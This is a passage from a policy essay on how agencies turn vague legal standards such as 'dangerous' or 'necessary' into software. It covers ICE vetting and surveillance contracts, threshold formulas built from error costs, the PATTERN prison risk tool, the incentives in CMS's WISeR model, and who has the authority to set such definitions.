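A builder today could also skip the training labels and paste the phrase into a prompt, as Lavingia did with "direct patient care," but would still have no labels to check the model's answers against.

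### What replaced the software

ICE answered the letters by playing down the project. A spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the request for information was "simply that," an opportunity to learn what current technology could do. This was reasonable, since ICE had not yet hired anyone. But according to The Intercept, when a company warned in July that civil liberties lawyers had stopped a similar FBI project, the agency replied, "We will continue to do it until someone says that we can't."

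By late November ICE had renamed the program Visa Lifecycle Vetting. Truthout reported that officials were now asking software companies for algorithms to assess the threat from visa holders already in the country, with continuing social media surveillance of anyone they considered high risk.

In May 2018 The Washington Post reported that ICE had dropped the machine-learning requirement. An official told the newspaper that no "out-of-the-box" software could deliver the quality of monitoring ICE wanted, as quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018). Levinson-Waldman asked whether ICE had realized only that the software didn't exist yet, or also that the idea was a fantasy. If ICE was only waiting for better software, it could try again later.

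ICE hired people instead, and General Dynamics won the $113 million contract. ManTech, a rival bidder, protested, Washington Technology reported in *ManTech protests General Dynamics win of controversial DHS-ICE contract* (2018). The government had compared the bids on corporate experience, key personnel, staffing and price, according to a later article, *ManTech gets second chance at visa vetting contract* (2018). None of these criteria required bidders to show that their analysts could recognize a future contributor or a future terrorist.

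Human Rights Watch welcomed the change in *US Immigration Officials Pull Plug on High-Tech 'Extreme Vetting'*, but warned that the human screeners would keep using criteria from the travel ban. They would have no definition of a positive contribution either. Two screeners could easily disagree about the grandmother, but their disagreement would at least be a sign that the criterion was unclear.

### "Anti-American" views

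US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for citizenship, green cards and many work permits. On August 19, 2025, it announced guidance in *Clarifying Discretionary Factors in Certain Immigration Benefit Requests*. Where officers have discretion, they now consider whether an applicant has "endorsed, promoted, supported, or otherwise espoused" anti-American views, as quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Such support counts as an "overwhelmingly negative" factor, according to JURIST's *US immigration officers told to scrutinize applicants for 'anti-American' views*.

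This standard has more legal content than "positively contributing" did. Asian Journal reported that USCIS referred to section 313(a) of the immigration act, which bars people from citizenship if, for example, they advocate overthrowing the government. An officer can compare a post with that rule. It is much harder to say whether a post calling the United States a racist country is anti-American, and USCIS gave no exhaustive list of anti-American views, according to *USCIS Policy Update* on the law firm site Visaserve. The guidance also covers social media content "by, or involving" the applicant, so a post that someone else wrote might count.

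The legal argument for the policy is serious. Congress wrote that USCIS "may" grant many benefits, so the agency can refuse people who meet every other requirement. Jacobs (2025), writing for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors less immigration, argued that USCIS therefore gets its discretion directly from the statute. A USCIS spokesman called immigration benefits "a privilege, not a right" in the agency's announcement. But the power to weigh a person's views does not define which views are anti-American. The officer's interpretation can affect ordinary applications. MIT advised its foreign students that the review would cover work permits and changes of visa status.

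Officers may also rely on thin evidence of character. In June 2026 a lawyer challenged USCIS for allegedly citing LinkedIn connection requests as a reason to doubt a citizenship applicant's character (Chowdhury, 2026, *Can a LinkedIn request affect your US citizenship?*). People often send these requests to strangers, and sending one takes only a click.

The State Department, which issues visas abroad, does its own social media screening. In August 2026 a news site reported that an internal memo extended this screening to foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican professionals, who would have to open their accounts to consular officers. The department defended its online screening but would not confirm the memo, according to Prokerala's *US defends wider social media visa checks*.

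### Contracts for ranking and monitoring people

ICE's more recent contract documents contain far more numbers than the 2017 plan did. Its draft *Performance Work Statement*, published in October 2025, covers 28 contract staff who would search databases and social media for people ICE wants to arrest. It ranks leads by urgency and sets a time limit for developing each one.

| Priority | Examples | Time limit |
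|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Terrorism threats; convictions for crimes such as murder or rape | 30 minutes |
| High | A violent felony conviction; three or more felony convictions | 1 hour |
| Normal | A conviction for a nonviolent felony or violent misdemeanor | 3 hours |
| Low | A nonviolent misdemeanor conviction; a "significant arrest history" without convictions | 8 hours |

An analyst can apply most of these rules by reading a criminal record. They are much clearer than a score for future contribution, and government staff would review each lead before sending it to a field office. But the contract also covers people who "pose a danger to national security, public safety," or who "otherwise meet ICE's law enforcement mission." ICE does not define danger in the draft, and the last category could include almost anyone it wants to deport.

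The draft sets targets for speed and volume. A contractor has to finish at least 75% of cases on time, and finishing more than 95% counts as "exceptional." Each analyst has to refer at least 35% of assigned cases a month, and a case counts as a referral even if the analyst finds that the person has died or left the country. These targets reward finding out where people are, but none of them measures how often the people ranked as urgent turn out to be dangerous.

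In September 2026, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract to help it monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud before they happen, Wilkinson (2026) reports in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*. Another company had provided a similar service from 2020 to 2025. In its earlier request to companies, ICE listed court records, social media posts, travel data and location data among the information it wanted.

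Unlike positive contribution, crime and fraud have legal definitions, so someone could eventually check these predictions against convictions, though convictions are an incomplete record. But ICE asked for "potentially criminal" behavior, and nearly any behavior is potentially criminal. A man who moves money between three bank accounts may be laundering it or paying for a kitchen renovation. When Wilkinson asked what safeguards would prevent misuse, a DHS spokesperson declined to discuss "law enforcement sensitive methods," so the public doesn't know what the system will treat as a warning sign or whether anyone will count the false alarms.

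ICE has also bought general monitoring software. In October 2025, Schwenk reported in *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* that the agency had bought a tool from Zignal Labs. Kimery (2026) described a contract with Hootsuite that includes image recognition and searches of old posts, in *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions*. Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026) reports that a leaked document lists dozens of surveillance tools available to ICE. A list of tools shows what ICE can search, but not what its staff search for or what they do with a match.

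DHS tries to keep its contractors from making legal decisions. In one contract's *Statement of Objectives*, DHS reserved all authority over the "interpretation of laws of the United States," but also promised not to control the contractor's method. That division is sensible for looking up addresses, but if the job is to find dangerous people and DHS has not defined "dangerous," the contractor has to interpret the word to choose a method.

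## Setting cut-offs, error costs and contractor pay

Even a contractor with a clear definition of "dangerous" would have to decide how likely danger must be before anyone acts on it. Suppose a model gives a defendant a 30% chance of committing a violent crime before trial. A judge can't tell from that number alone whether to jail the defendant. Someone has to set a threshold, and any threshold implies a view of how bad it is to jail a defendant who wouldn't have committed a violent crime, compared with releasing one who would.

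### From error costs to a threshold

Jailing a person who would have done no harm is a false positive, and releasing a person who then commits a violent crime is a false negative. Let c_FP and c_FN be the costs of these errors, and let p be the estimated probability of a violent crime.

- If the court jails everyone with this score, it is wrong about a share 1 − p of them, at an average cost of (1 − p)·c_FP per person.
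- If it releases them all, it is wrong about a share p, at an average cost of p·c_FN.

Jailing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)·c_FP is less than p·c_FN. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

| How bad the errors are | c_FP | c_FN | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| False positive ten times worse | 10 | 1 | 10/11, or about 0.91 |
| False negative ten times worse | 1 | 10 | 1/11, or about 0.09 |

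The defendant with a 30% risk goes home under the first two settings and to jail under the third.

Courts make similar choices when they set standards of proof. A plaintiff in a civil suit usually wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than not, which makes sense if a mistake is equally bad for either side. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which would put the probability of guilt needed for conviction at about 0.91. Federal bail law requires "clear and convincing evidence" before a judge jails someone as dangerous, but it does not specify how likely a future crime has to be.

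Many machine-learning libraries classify cases using a default cut-off of 0.5. A builder who keeps that default implicitly claims that false positives and false negatives are equally bad under the law. That may be right for some decisions, but it is unlikely to be right for bail, cancer screening and parking fines alike.

People disagree about how bad each kind of error is, and more data will not settle the disagreement. Greene and colleagues note that utilitarians, who judge punishment by its results, will generally accept more false positives to protect the public. Retributivists, who think punishment should be for a past crime, object to basing it on a prediction at all, so no threshold would satisfy them.

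The formula also works only if p is roughly right for the person being scored. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores from taking food stamps because a fraud-detection system had flagged their sales as suspicious. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, explain that the stores served East African Muslims. Women in these communities often shopped in groups of two or three, and many families lacked transportation, so they bought more on each trip. They also tended to order meat by the dollar. Large purchases minutes apart, for even-dollar amounts, were therefore normal at these stores. A higher threshold might have spared them, but it would have let more real fraud through elsewhere. The system needed a better estimate of p for stores like these.

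Agencies often let the software vendor set the threshold. According to Mulligan and Bamberger, government buyers usually have no say in how a system trades false positives against false negatives. An outsider who knows the threshold t can still infer the relative cost it assigns to the two errors, since c_FP/c_FN = t/(1 − t).

### Risk levels for federal prisoners

In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress told the Justice Department to sort federal prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk of recidivism. It did not say how much risk belonged in each level. The department built a points-based tool called PATTERN. On the scale for men's general recidivism, a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age and a man over 60 gets none. A long criminal record can add as many as 40 points, and completing 11 or more programs subtracts 12. Total scores range from −22 to 109.

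The boundary between low and medium risk matters most. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of programming, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk. Over two years, that is roughly 240 days of credit at the standard rate and 360 at the higher one. Prisoners at minimum or low risk can generally use the credits to move early to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release, while those at medium or high risk have to petition the warden.

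PATTERN's developers described the original cut-offs as multiples of the average recidivism rate. "High" risk, for example, began at 1.66 times the average in one version and 1.5 times in the next. But the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) points out that the share of prisoners in each level stayed about the same when the multiples changed, and concludes that the multiples appeared to have been chosen to produce those shares. ICE's demand for 10,000 leads a year would similarly have put the threshold wherever it produced enough names. A cut-off chosen this way has no fixed connection to the harm that errors cause, and the same share of prisoners would still be "high risk" if every prisoner's risk fell by half.

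The reviewers also found coding errors and that, for more than 20% of prisoners, the risk level staff had recorded by hand differed from the one a computer calculated. The Bureau of Prisons automated the scoring in 2021. The corrected version, PATTERN 1.3, at first kept the old population shares, which put men with 12 to 32 points in the low-risk level.

In April 2022 the Attorney General widened that range to 6–39 points. According to the Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), the change was meant to let more people earn credits and reduce racial disparities while still protecting the public. The report estimated the effect using data on men released in 2016 and 2017.

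| Men at minimum or low general risk | Old cut-offs | New cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44.0% | 55.2% |
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |

White men had been 1.76 times as likely as Black men to fall in the lower-risk levels. The department reported that the new cut-offs would reduce this ratio to 1.42, but its own percentages give a smaller reduction, to 1.51.

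Moving the cut-off exchanged one kind of error for another. Under the old cut-offs, 36% of the men who stayed out of trouble for three years had been rated medium or high risk, and 21% of those who were arrested or returned to prison had been rated minimum or low. The department's figures for the new cut-offs imply rates of about 24% and 33%. (The old rates come from men released slightly earlier, so the comparison is approximate.)

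The men who moved from medium to low had scores of 33 to 39, and the published rates suggest that about half of men with such scores were arrested or returned to prison within three years. A cut-off near 50% implies that the two errors are about equally bad. PATTERN also has a separate scale for violent recidivism, and a prisoner's final level is the higher of the two. The Attorney General did not change the violent cut-offs. Among men, 9.2% of the low band and 20.2% of the medium band were arrested for violence, so the risk at the boundary probably lies between those figures. A cut-off in that range would imply that missing a future violent arrest is roughly four to ten times as bad as wrongly holding a man back.

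It is reasonable to treat mistakes about violence as more serious, but the Department of Justice did not state either ratio. It called the recidivism rates in the new lower-risk levels "consistent with public safety," which is hard to dispute because the phrase doesn't specify what rate would be too high.

Patricia Richman, who works on sentencing for federal public defenders, called the change "an important step," according to WABE's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias*. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor, objected that women would be less able to benefit despite their lower risk. The share of women in the lower-risk levels did rise less than men's, from 78.3% to 83.2%, but it was already much higher. The cut-offs for women and men also seem to fall at similar levels of risk. Recidivism was 35.4% in the women's low band and 32.7% in the men's, and slightly above 60% in both medium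 bands.

The new cut-offs did not correct the scores themselves. In the samples the department used, Black and Hispanic men had slightly lower recidivism than white men with the same general score, so a single cut-off was somewhat stricter for them. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) found that this problem persisted among people released in fiscal year 2019. It also found that, depending on the scale and follow-up period, a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a 74.5% to 77.6% chance of scoring higher than one who did not. That is good evidence that PATTERN ranks people fairly well, but it can't show whether the cut-offs are in the right place, because the figures would be the same wherever they were set.

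In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a broader review, *Federal Prisons*. It reports that PATTERN 1.3 was still the newest version and that about 75% of new prisoners in the group studied had their first risk assessment on time. The Justice Department's duty to report to Congress each year had expired in 2025, and GAO suggested that Congress consider extending it.

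A favorable score did not guarantee an earlier move. For 71% of the 29,934 people who became eligible during part of 2024, the Bureau did not apply every credit they had earned toward a halfway house or home confinement, according to GAO figures quoted in BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026). Changing the cut-off would have helped them only if the Bureau had also applied those credits.

### Removing release from the options

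ICE changed its Risk Classification Assessment in the opposite direction. The software, introduced nationally in about 2013, rated the flight risk and danger of people ICE had arrested for immigration violations. It then recommended detention or release, or referred the case to a supervisor. For many of these people, immigration law allows either detention or release while their cases proceed.

In 2017 ICE removed release from the software's possible recommendations, although Congress had not changed the law on who could be released. The software could still rate someone as low risk, but it would then recommend detention or send the case to a supervisor.

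In the formula, a system that recommends detention at every score has a threshold of zero. That threshold is right only if c_FP is zero, meaning that nothing is lost by locking up someone who would have come to every hearing and harmed nobody. An official would probably find it difficult to defend that position in writing, but nobody has to write it down to change a software setting.

In 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders sued over ICE detention in the New York area (*Velesaca v. Decker*). They cited ICE data showing that the local office had released about 47% of people rated low risk from 2013 to June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019. Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction that year, requiring ICE to consider each person individually.

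The software may not have caused the whole drop. In January 2017, President Trump had ordered officials to detain more people, and officers made the final decisions. But after the change, officers who wanted to release someone could no longer cite the software's recommendation.

### Paying companies from the care they deny

The way an agency pays a contractor can also influence a threshold. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and some disabled Americans, generally covers only care that is "reasonable and necessary," a phrase the statute does not define. In January 2026 CMS, which also runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial applies to services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations, in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington.

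Six technology companies do the reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient. Otherwise, a company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS pays the companies a share of "averted spending." For a claim denied at the payment stage, CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* starts with the amount Medicare would have paid, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and timeliness. For requests made in advance, CMS multiplies the number that did not lead to a paid claim by the average past payment in the region, according to the National Law Review.

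In an example with invented rates, a company denies a $1,500 service. A 10% discount leaves $1,350, a 12% payment rate gives $162, and a quality adjustment of 0.95 reduces the payment to about $154. The company would have earned nothing for approving the service.

A simple model shows how this can move the threshold. Let p now be the probability that a service fails Medicare's criteria, and let B be what the company earns from a denial. Suppose an audit catches a wrong denial with probability a and then costs the company K, while a wrong approval costs it nothing. Denying pays when B is greater than (1 − p)·a·K, which means:

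p > 1 − B/(a·K)

If B is $150, auditors catch 5% of wrong denials and the company pays $1,000 for each one caught, then a·K is $50. That is less than B, so the company would profit from denying every request, including those it knew to be valid. If CMS thought that denying necessary care was ten times as bad as paying for unnecessary care, it would want a threshold of 0.91. With the same B and audit rate, the penalty would have to be about $33,000 for each wrong denial caught.

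Real companies have other reasons to be careful, such as keeping the contract. CMS has also promised that licensed clinicians, not software, will make the final decision to refuse a request. The payments depend on requests that never led to a paid claim, so a company gains nothing from a denial if the doctor tries again and Medicare eventually pays. It does gain if the doctor or patient gives up, which may have little to do with whether the care was necessary.

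CMS has a serious case for the trial. The *WISeR Model RFA*, its invitation to companies, puts wasteful spending at an estimated 25% of all health spending. Doctors in traditional Medicare usually earn more by doing more, so the existing system already has a financial bias toward treatment. Paying companies a fixed fee would have problems too, since a company could collect it while approving every request without review.

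CMS also argues that the standard itself stays the same. Its *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet* says the companies enforce existing coverage criteria and are paid partly based on speed, accuracy and doctors' experience of the process. Benesch, another law firm, describes audits, real-time reporting and CMS's right to withhold or recover payments. The law authorizing such trials also limits them to ways of saving money that preserve or improve quality of care.

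Existing criteria limit what a company can refuse, but if a rule requires a patient to have tried physical therapy before surgery, a reviewer still has to decide whether a two-line note from a therapist is enough proof. A company could become much stricter about such notes without changing the wording of the criteria.

KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that the companies' rewards depend partly on how much care they deny. It adds that similar reviews in private Medicare plans have drawn scrutiny for delaying and denying necessary care. The House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to block funding for WISeR, but Congress left the ban out of the spending law enacted in February 2026.

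Lower spending would be weak evidence that the trial works, because refusing a necessary operation saves as much as refusing a useless one of the same price. In a better test, doctors with no share in the savings would review a random sample of approvals and denials without knowing what the company had decided. CMS could then pay each company a fixed fee and deduct money for wrong approvals and wrong denials. If auditors caught both equally often and CMS deducted ten times as much for a wrong denial as for a wrong approval, the company's most profitable threshold would be 0.91. CMS would first have to choose the ratio and put it in the contract.

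## Who should decide what the standard means

CMS would need the authority to decide that a wrong denial is ten times as bad as a wrong approval before it could write that ratio into a contract. Every choice a builder makes raises the same question of who has the authority to make it. Legislatures, agencies, courts, caseworkers, contractors, standards bodies and the people affected all have some claim to that authority.

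### What a legislature can settle

Voters can remove legislators, so a legislature has the strongest claim to decide who counts as disabled or dangerous. In his 2019 dissent in *Gundy v. United States*, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that the Constitution requires Congress to make the important policy choices itself and leave only details to others. Legislatures can be exact when they want to be, as Illinois was in defining "willful flight" and Congress was in specifying 80 hours.

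Legislators vote on words, usually without seeing the data that a program will use. Medical billing codes change every year, and Congress can't pass a new law each time.

A legislature can also step in after a failure. *Technological Due Process* (Danielle Citron, 2008) recounts that Texas legislators passed a bill in May 2007 requiring the state's benefits software to comply with federal law. A review that year had found that the software wrongly decided four of six test applications for food stamps. Federal law already bound the state, so the bill mostly repeated a requirement that the programmers had failed to implement.

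### The disability table of 1978

Social Security pays disability benefits to people who can do neither their old job nor, considering their age, education and work experience, any other substantial paid work "which exists in the national economy." Before 1978, a vocational expert usually testified at the hearing about whether such work existed for the applicant. Critics complained that these experts treated similar applicants differently. Congressional committees had been asking for clearer criteria since 1960.

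In 1978 the Social Security Administration proposed a table, took public comments and issued the final version as a regulation. The agency's staff manual, *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), gives the table's purpose as consistency. The table assigns a result to each combination of physical capacity, age, education and past work. The current version is *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404*.

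| Rule | Heaviest work the person can do | Age | Education | Past work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202.10 | Light | 50–54 | Limited, but can read | Unskilled or none | Not disabled |
| 202.09 | Light | 50–54 | Illiterate | Unskilled or none | Disabled |
| 201.09 | Sedentary | 50–54 | Limited or less | Unskilled or none | Disabled |
| 202.01 | Light | 55 or over | Limited or less | Unskilled or none | Disabled |

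Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back, applied for benefits in 1979. A judge at the agency found that she was 52, had a limited education and had done only unskilled work, but could still do light work. Those findings matched rule 202.10, so she lost. A federal appeals court sided with her because the agency had not named any particular jobs she could do.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), and all nine justices accepted the table. The Court reasoned that the number of jobs in the national economy doesn't depend on who applies, so the agency could settle it once, in public, instead of at every hearing. This saved a great deal of work, since more than 250,000 disability claims went to hearings each year. But how much Campbell could lift was specific to her, so the agency still had to decide it from evidence.

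The regulation protects that individual part in several ways. A claimant can dispute every finding that goes into the table. A row decides a case only if every fact matches it. The table does not decide cases that involve no loss of strength, such as those based on some mental illnesses, and judges must not apply the age limits "mechanically" to someone close to one of them.

Campbell's hearing shows that a good table cannot make up for poor fact-finding. Light work means lifting up to 20 pounds. One doctor had written that she could return to "light-duty work," and another that she could lift only up to 10 pounds. She told the judge that she could not lift things, but he never asked how much she could manage. Justice William Brennan, who agreed that the table was lawful, criticized him for not asking. If the judge had found that she could do only sedentary work, she would have qualified.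 The agency later found Campbell disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional problems that the first judge had not explored.

A published table is also easier to criticize and change. In 1983 the rows distinguished between people who could and could not communicate in English. The agency removed that distinction in 2020, after proposing the change and taking comments, so opponents knew exactly which applicants would lose. But some of the job data behind the table is old. The Labor Department last revised one source, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in 1991.

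The Court's distinction is a good starting point for builders. An agency with the necessary authority should settle questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as whether a missed court date counts as flight. Someone who can hear from the person affected should settle the rest, such as whether a defendant who missed court was in the hospital that morning.

### Judges after *Loper Bright*

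An agency's interpretation of a standard lasts only if the courts accept it. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered, even if the judge thought another reading was better. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they can still give weight to an agency's experience.

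Congress can still delegate. If Congress tells an agency to define a term, or uses a flexible word such as "reasonable" to give it discretion, the court checks whether the agency stayed within its limits and properly explained its decision. The disability table would probably survive this test, because the Social Security Act directs the agency to adopt rules about proof and evidence. The Court upheld the table a year before *Chevron*, so its decision did not depend on that doctrine. But words of delegation do not guarantee that a definition will survive, as the October 2026 ruling against CMS on medical frailty shows.

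This makes an agency's definition less permanent than it used to be. If a builder keeps each definition in one place in the code, with its legal source, someone can replace it quickly after a ruling.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued in *Loper Bright* that courts are good at resolving statutory ambiguity and that agencies have no special skill in it. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that many gaps in statutes call for expertise or policy choices, such as deciding when a chain of amino acids is long or complex enough to count as a "protein" under drug law. Most of the questions builders face resemble Kagan's example. A judge can say whether "frail" requires impairment, but legal training is little help in choosing between an acuity score of 60 and 70.

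Courts also depend on someone to bring a case and explain what the software did. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin man challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, partly because it took gender into account. The state said that COMPAS compared each person with others of the same gender. According to Mulligan and Bamberger, the courts could never determine how it actually used gender. Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use the scores if they also received written warnings, including one that nobody had finished checking the tool on Wisconsin's population. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government called the use of gender "a serious constitutional question," but advised the Court not to take the case because nobody knew how COMPAS handled gender, and the Court declined to hear it.

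### Caseworkers and programmers in Colorado

Caseworkers talk to the people whose cases they decide, so they can notice facts that no form covers. They also make policy when the official policy is unclear or contradictory, as the political scientist Evelyn Brodkin found in welfare offices. Citron points out that these informal practices never go through rulemaking and that software can make them permanent.

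When Colorado automated its benefits system in 2004, the software recommended who should get Medicaid and food stamps, and caseworkers reviewed the recommendations and made the final decisions. Between September 2004 and April 2007, according to Citron, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law contained. Another refused pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility." The system also wrongly gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify.

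In most of these examples, the law was clear and the code contradicted it. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes such errors in benefits systems more often to mistakes or inattention. So even when the right body writes a good definition, someone still has to check the program against it. Colorado tried its software in a few counties for only 20 days before using it statewide, and the contractor had not tested whether the rules matched the law.

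Review by caseworkers did not solve the problem. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. Citron blames this partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Caseworkers did notice some of the errors, but they lacked the power to correct a rule. They entered false data to get around the errors instead, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for doing so. A newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, and the programmers fixed it in March 2007.

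Citron describes Colorado as a worst case, and it involved software that is now two decades old. But she suggests that smaller distortions may do damage for longer because nobody notices them. Programmers can also influence which policies are adopted. A legal services worker told Citron that technology staff in Massachusetts had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

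### Buying policy from a vendor

A contractor may be the first to discover that a legal term is unclear, because it has to choose a meaning for it to write the code. It also usually knows more than the agency about what software can do. Mulligan and Bamberger accept that buying a finished product can be a realistic choice for an agency with few technical staff.

They object that the agency buys policy along with the product. The vendor has chosen the training data, the target variable and the trade-off between errors, and these choices can change who gets a benefit or goes to jail. If the agency made the same choices in a regulation, it would normally have to use notice-and-comment rulemaking and give reasons that a court could review. But federal law exempts contracts and internal management from that procedure. Procurement rules protect interests such as price and fair competition between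 bidders, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. ManTech could protest when another company won ICE's visa-vetting contract, but the people whom that company would investigate could not.

Mulligan and Bamberger give the example of PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. Dozens of police departments adopted it without any public process. Its designers adapted a model from earthquake science, assuming that one crime sets off others nearby, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. That assumption is a theory about crime. It may be a reasonable guess for burglary, but a police chief could want to know whether it also applies to bar fights.

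Some agencies do not treat these choices as policy that needs public feedback. The IRS has said that its predictive modeling is "internal enforcement policy" and does not require public feedback while under development. There is a good argument for some secrecy, since a published audit formula would help people cheat. But the IRS could ask the public whether it should look for the most errors or the most money, without revealing which deductions attract attention.

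Agencies often could not explain these choices even if they wanted to. In a 2018 study that Mulligan and Bamberger cite, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public-records requests about six kinds of algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, which uses the child welfare tool that predicts foster placement, provided both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Only one of 16 courts supplied any information about its risk-assessment tool, though many of the courts claimed a legal exemption and may have known more than they disclosed. The documents that agencies did release are stronger evidence, because in most cases they showed that the agency had no access to the algorithm or the model's design. Most agencies also had no record of what problem the model should solve or how to measure success.

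A newer system can make it even harder to say who chose a rule. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, quotes a state agency's claim that its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Even if that were true, the agency would still have to compare each rule with the law, which Colorado failed to do.

### Technical standards in Europe

The European Union gives part of this work to standards bodies, which also write specifications for products like toys and elevators. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and training data that is "sufficiently representative," but it doesn't put numbers on these duties. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that supply the technical detail. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference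 to it, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

This has advantages. The engineers on a standards committee know how to test a system, their work applies in all 27 member countries, and they can revise a standard without a new act of parliament. But the committees missed their original deadline of April 2025, which is partly why the EU postponed the high-risk duties due to begin in August 2026. Rules for uses such as hiring and public benefits now start in December 2027, and rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start in August 2028.

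Who writes a standard matters more than how late it arrives. Engineers can agree on how to measure a system's error rate, but how many eligible people a benefits system may wrongly reject is a question of values. Companies can more easily afford to send employees to years of committee meetings than a charity for disabled people can. Albiston and colleagues warn that private compliance structures can create the appearance of following a law without serving its purpose. Standards bodies also usually charge for their documents, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must have free access to several toy-safety standards because they form part of EU law.

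A sensible division would let the standard specify how to measure and report errors, and let a legislature or public agency decide what error rate is acceptable.

### The people a system will judge

People who live with a decision often know things that its designers don't. Before the Department of Agriculture barred the East African grocery stores from taking food stamps, it could easily have learned from any regular customer that some families spent as much as $150 on a whole goat and froze it.

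In The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Governance in AI*, Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan describe several ways to get such knowledge into a system's design. An agency can invite written comments, hold consultations, alternate expert review with public feedback, or have members of the public work on the design directly. They suggest using measurement theory in each to expose the design's assumptions. A person with multiple sclerosis may not be able to review source code, but can explain why two neurologist visits a year are poor evidence of whether someone can work.

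The people affected should not have the final say, however. They disagree with each other, and those who take part may not include everyone with something at stake. Defendants and crime victims would probably choose different bail thresholds, and organized groups can comment on a regulation much more easily than someone working two jobs. Officials may also now use software to sort the comments. Jacobs and Mulligan point out that sorting by "relevance" requires a definition of relevance, and that this definition affects which comments officials read.

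### Delay, consistency and deliberate vagueness

Critics of public rulemaking usually complain that it takes too long. Scholars cited by Citron argue that the cost of rulemaking and the risk of losing in court have led agencies to make policy in other ways. The disability table came 18 years after a congressional subcommittee asked for criteria. But Colorado's two-year delay in fixing a single rule suggests that skipping the procedure does not always save time. Rulemaking is easiest to justify for a choice that will decide thousands of cases. For a smaller choice, an agency can publish its interpretation, invite corrections and change it later.

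Supporters of automation also argue, correctly, that officials are inconsistent, as the vocational experts and the nurses in Arkansas were. But the disability table made decisions more consistent without a computer. Judges could apply its few printed pages by hand, so the improvement came from having a common rule. Software can apply such a rule faster, but it can apply a wrong rule just as consistently as a right one.

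Another argument is that an explicit score exposes policy that officials used to keep in their heads, though it does so only if someone publishes the method. PATTERN, the risk tool for federal prisoners, did this fairly well. The Justice Department published its points and cut-offs, so outsiders could calculate how the 2022 change affected different groups. Loomis, however, received a score but could not find out how the vendor had produced it.

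The hardest objection is that some vagueness is a deliberate compromise, so a builder who picks a number for "frail" may give one side a victory it could not win in a vote. But someone still has to approve or refuse each application even if the word stays undefined, and that decision should rest with whomever the legislature left it to. An agency with the power to define the term can choose a number and defend it publicly. Where the legislature left the term to judges, as Congress did with "undue hardship" in bankruptcy, the software can collect a debtor's income and expenses but should leave the conclusion to a judge.

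### Recording and approving the choices

None of this works unless the builder tells someone that there is a choice to make. A simple way is to keep a register of interpretive choices, with one entry for each place where the legal text allows more than one reading. An entry for a pretrial risk tool might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal text | "Serious risk that such person will flee" |
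| Open question | Does missing one court date count as fleeing? |
| Possible readings and their effect | Any missed date: 17% of released felony defendants in the 2009 figures. Still missing after a year: 3%. Left the area to avoid trial: no figures |
| Current setting | Predicts any missed date; the screen says "may miss court," not "flight risk" |
| Who can decide | The judges who will use the tool, subject to appeal |
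| Decision, reasons and date | Open |
| Review when | The law changes, a court interprets the phrase or better records become available |

The row on effects matters most because a judge who has never thought about target variables will immediately understand the difference between 17% and 3%.

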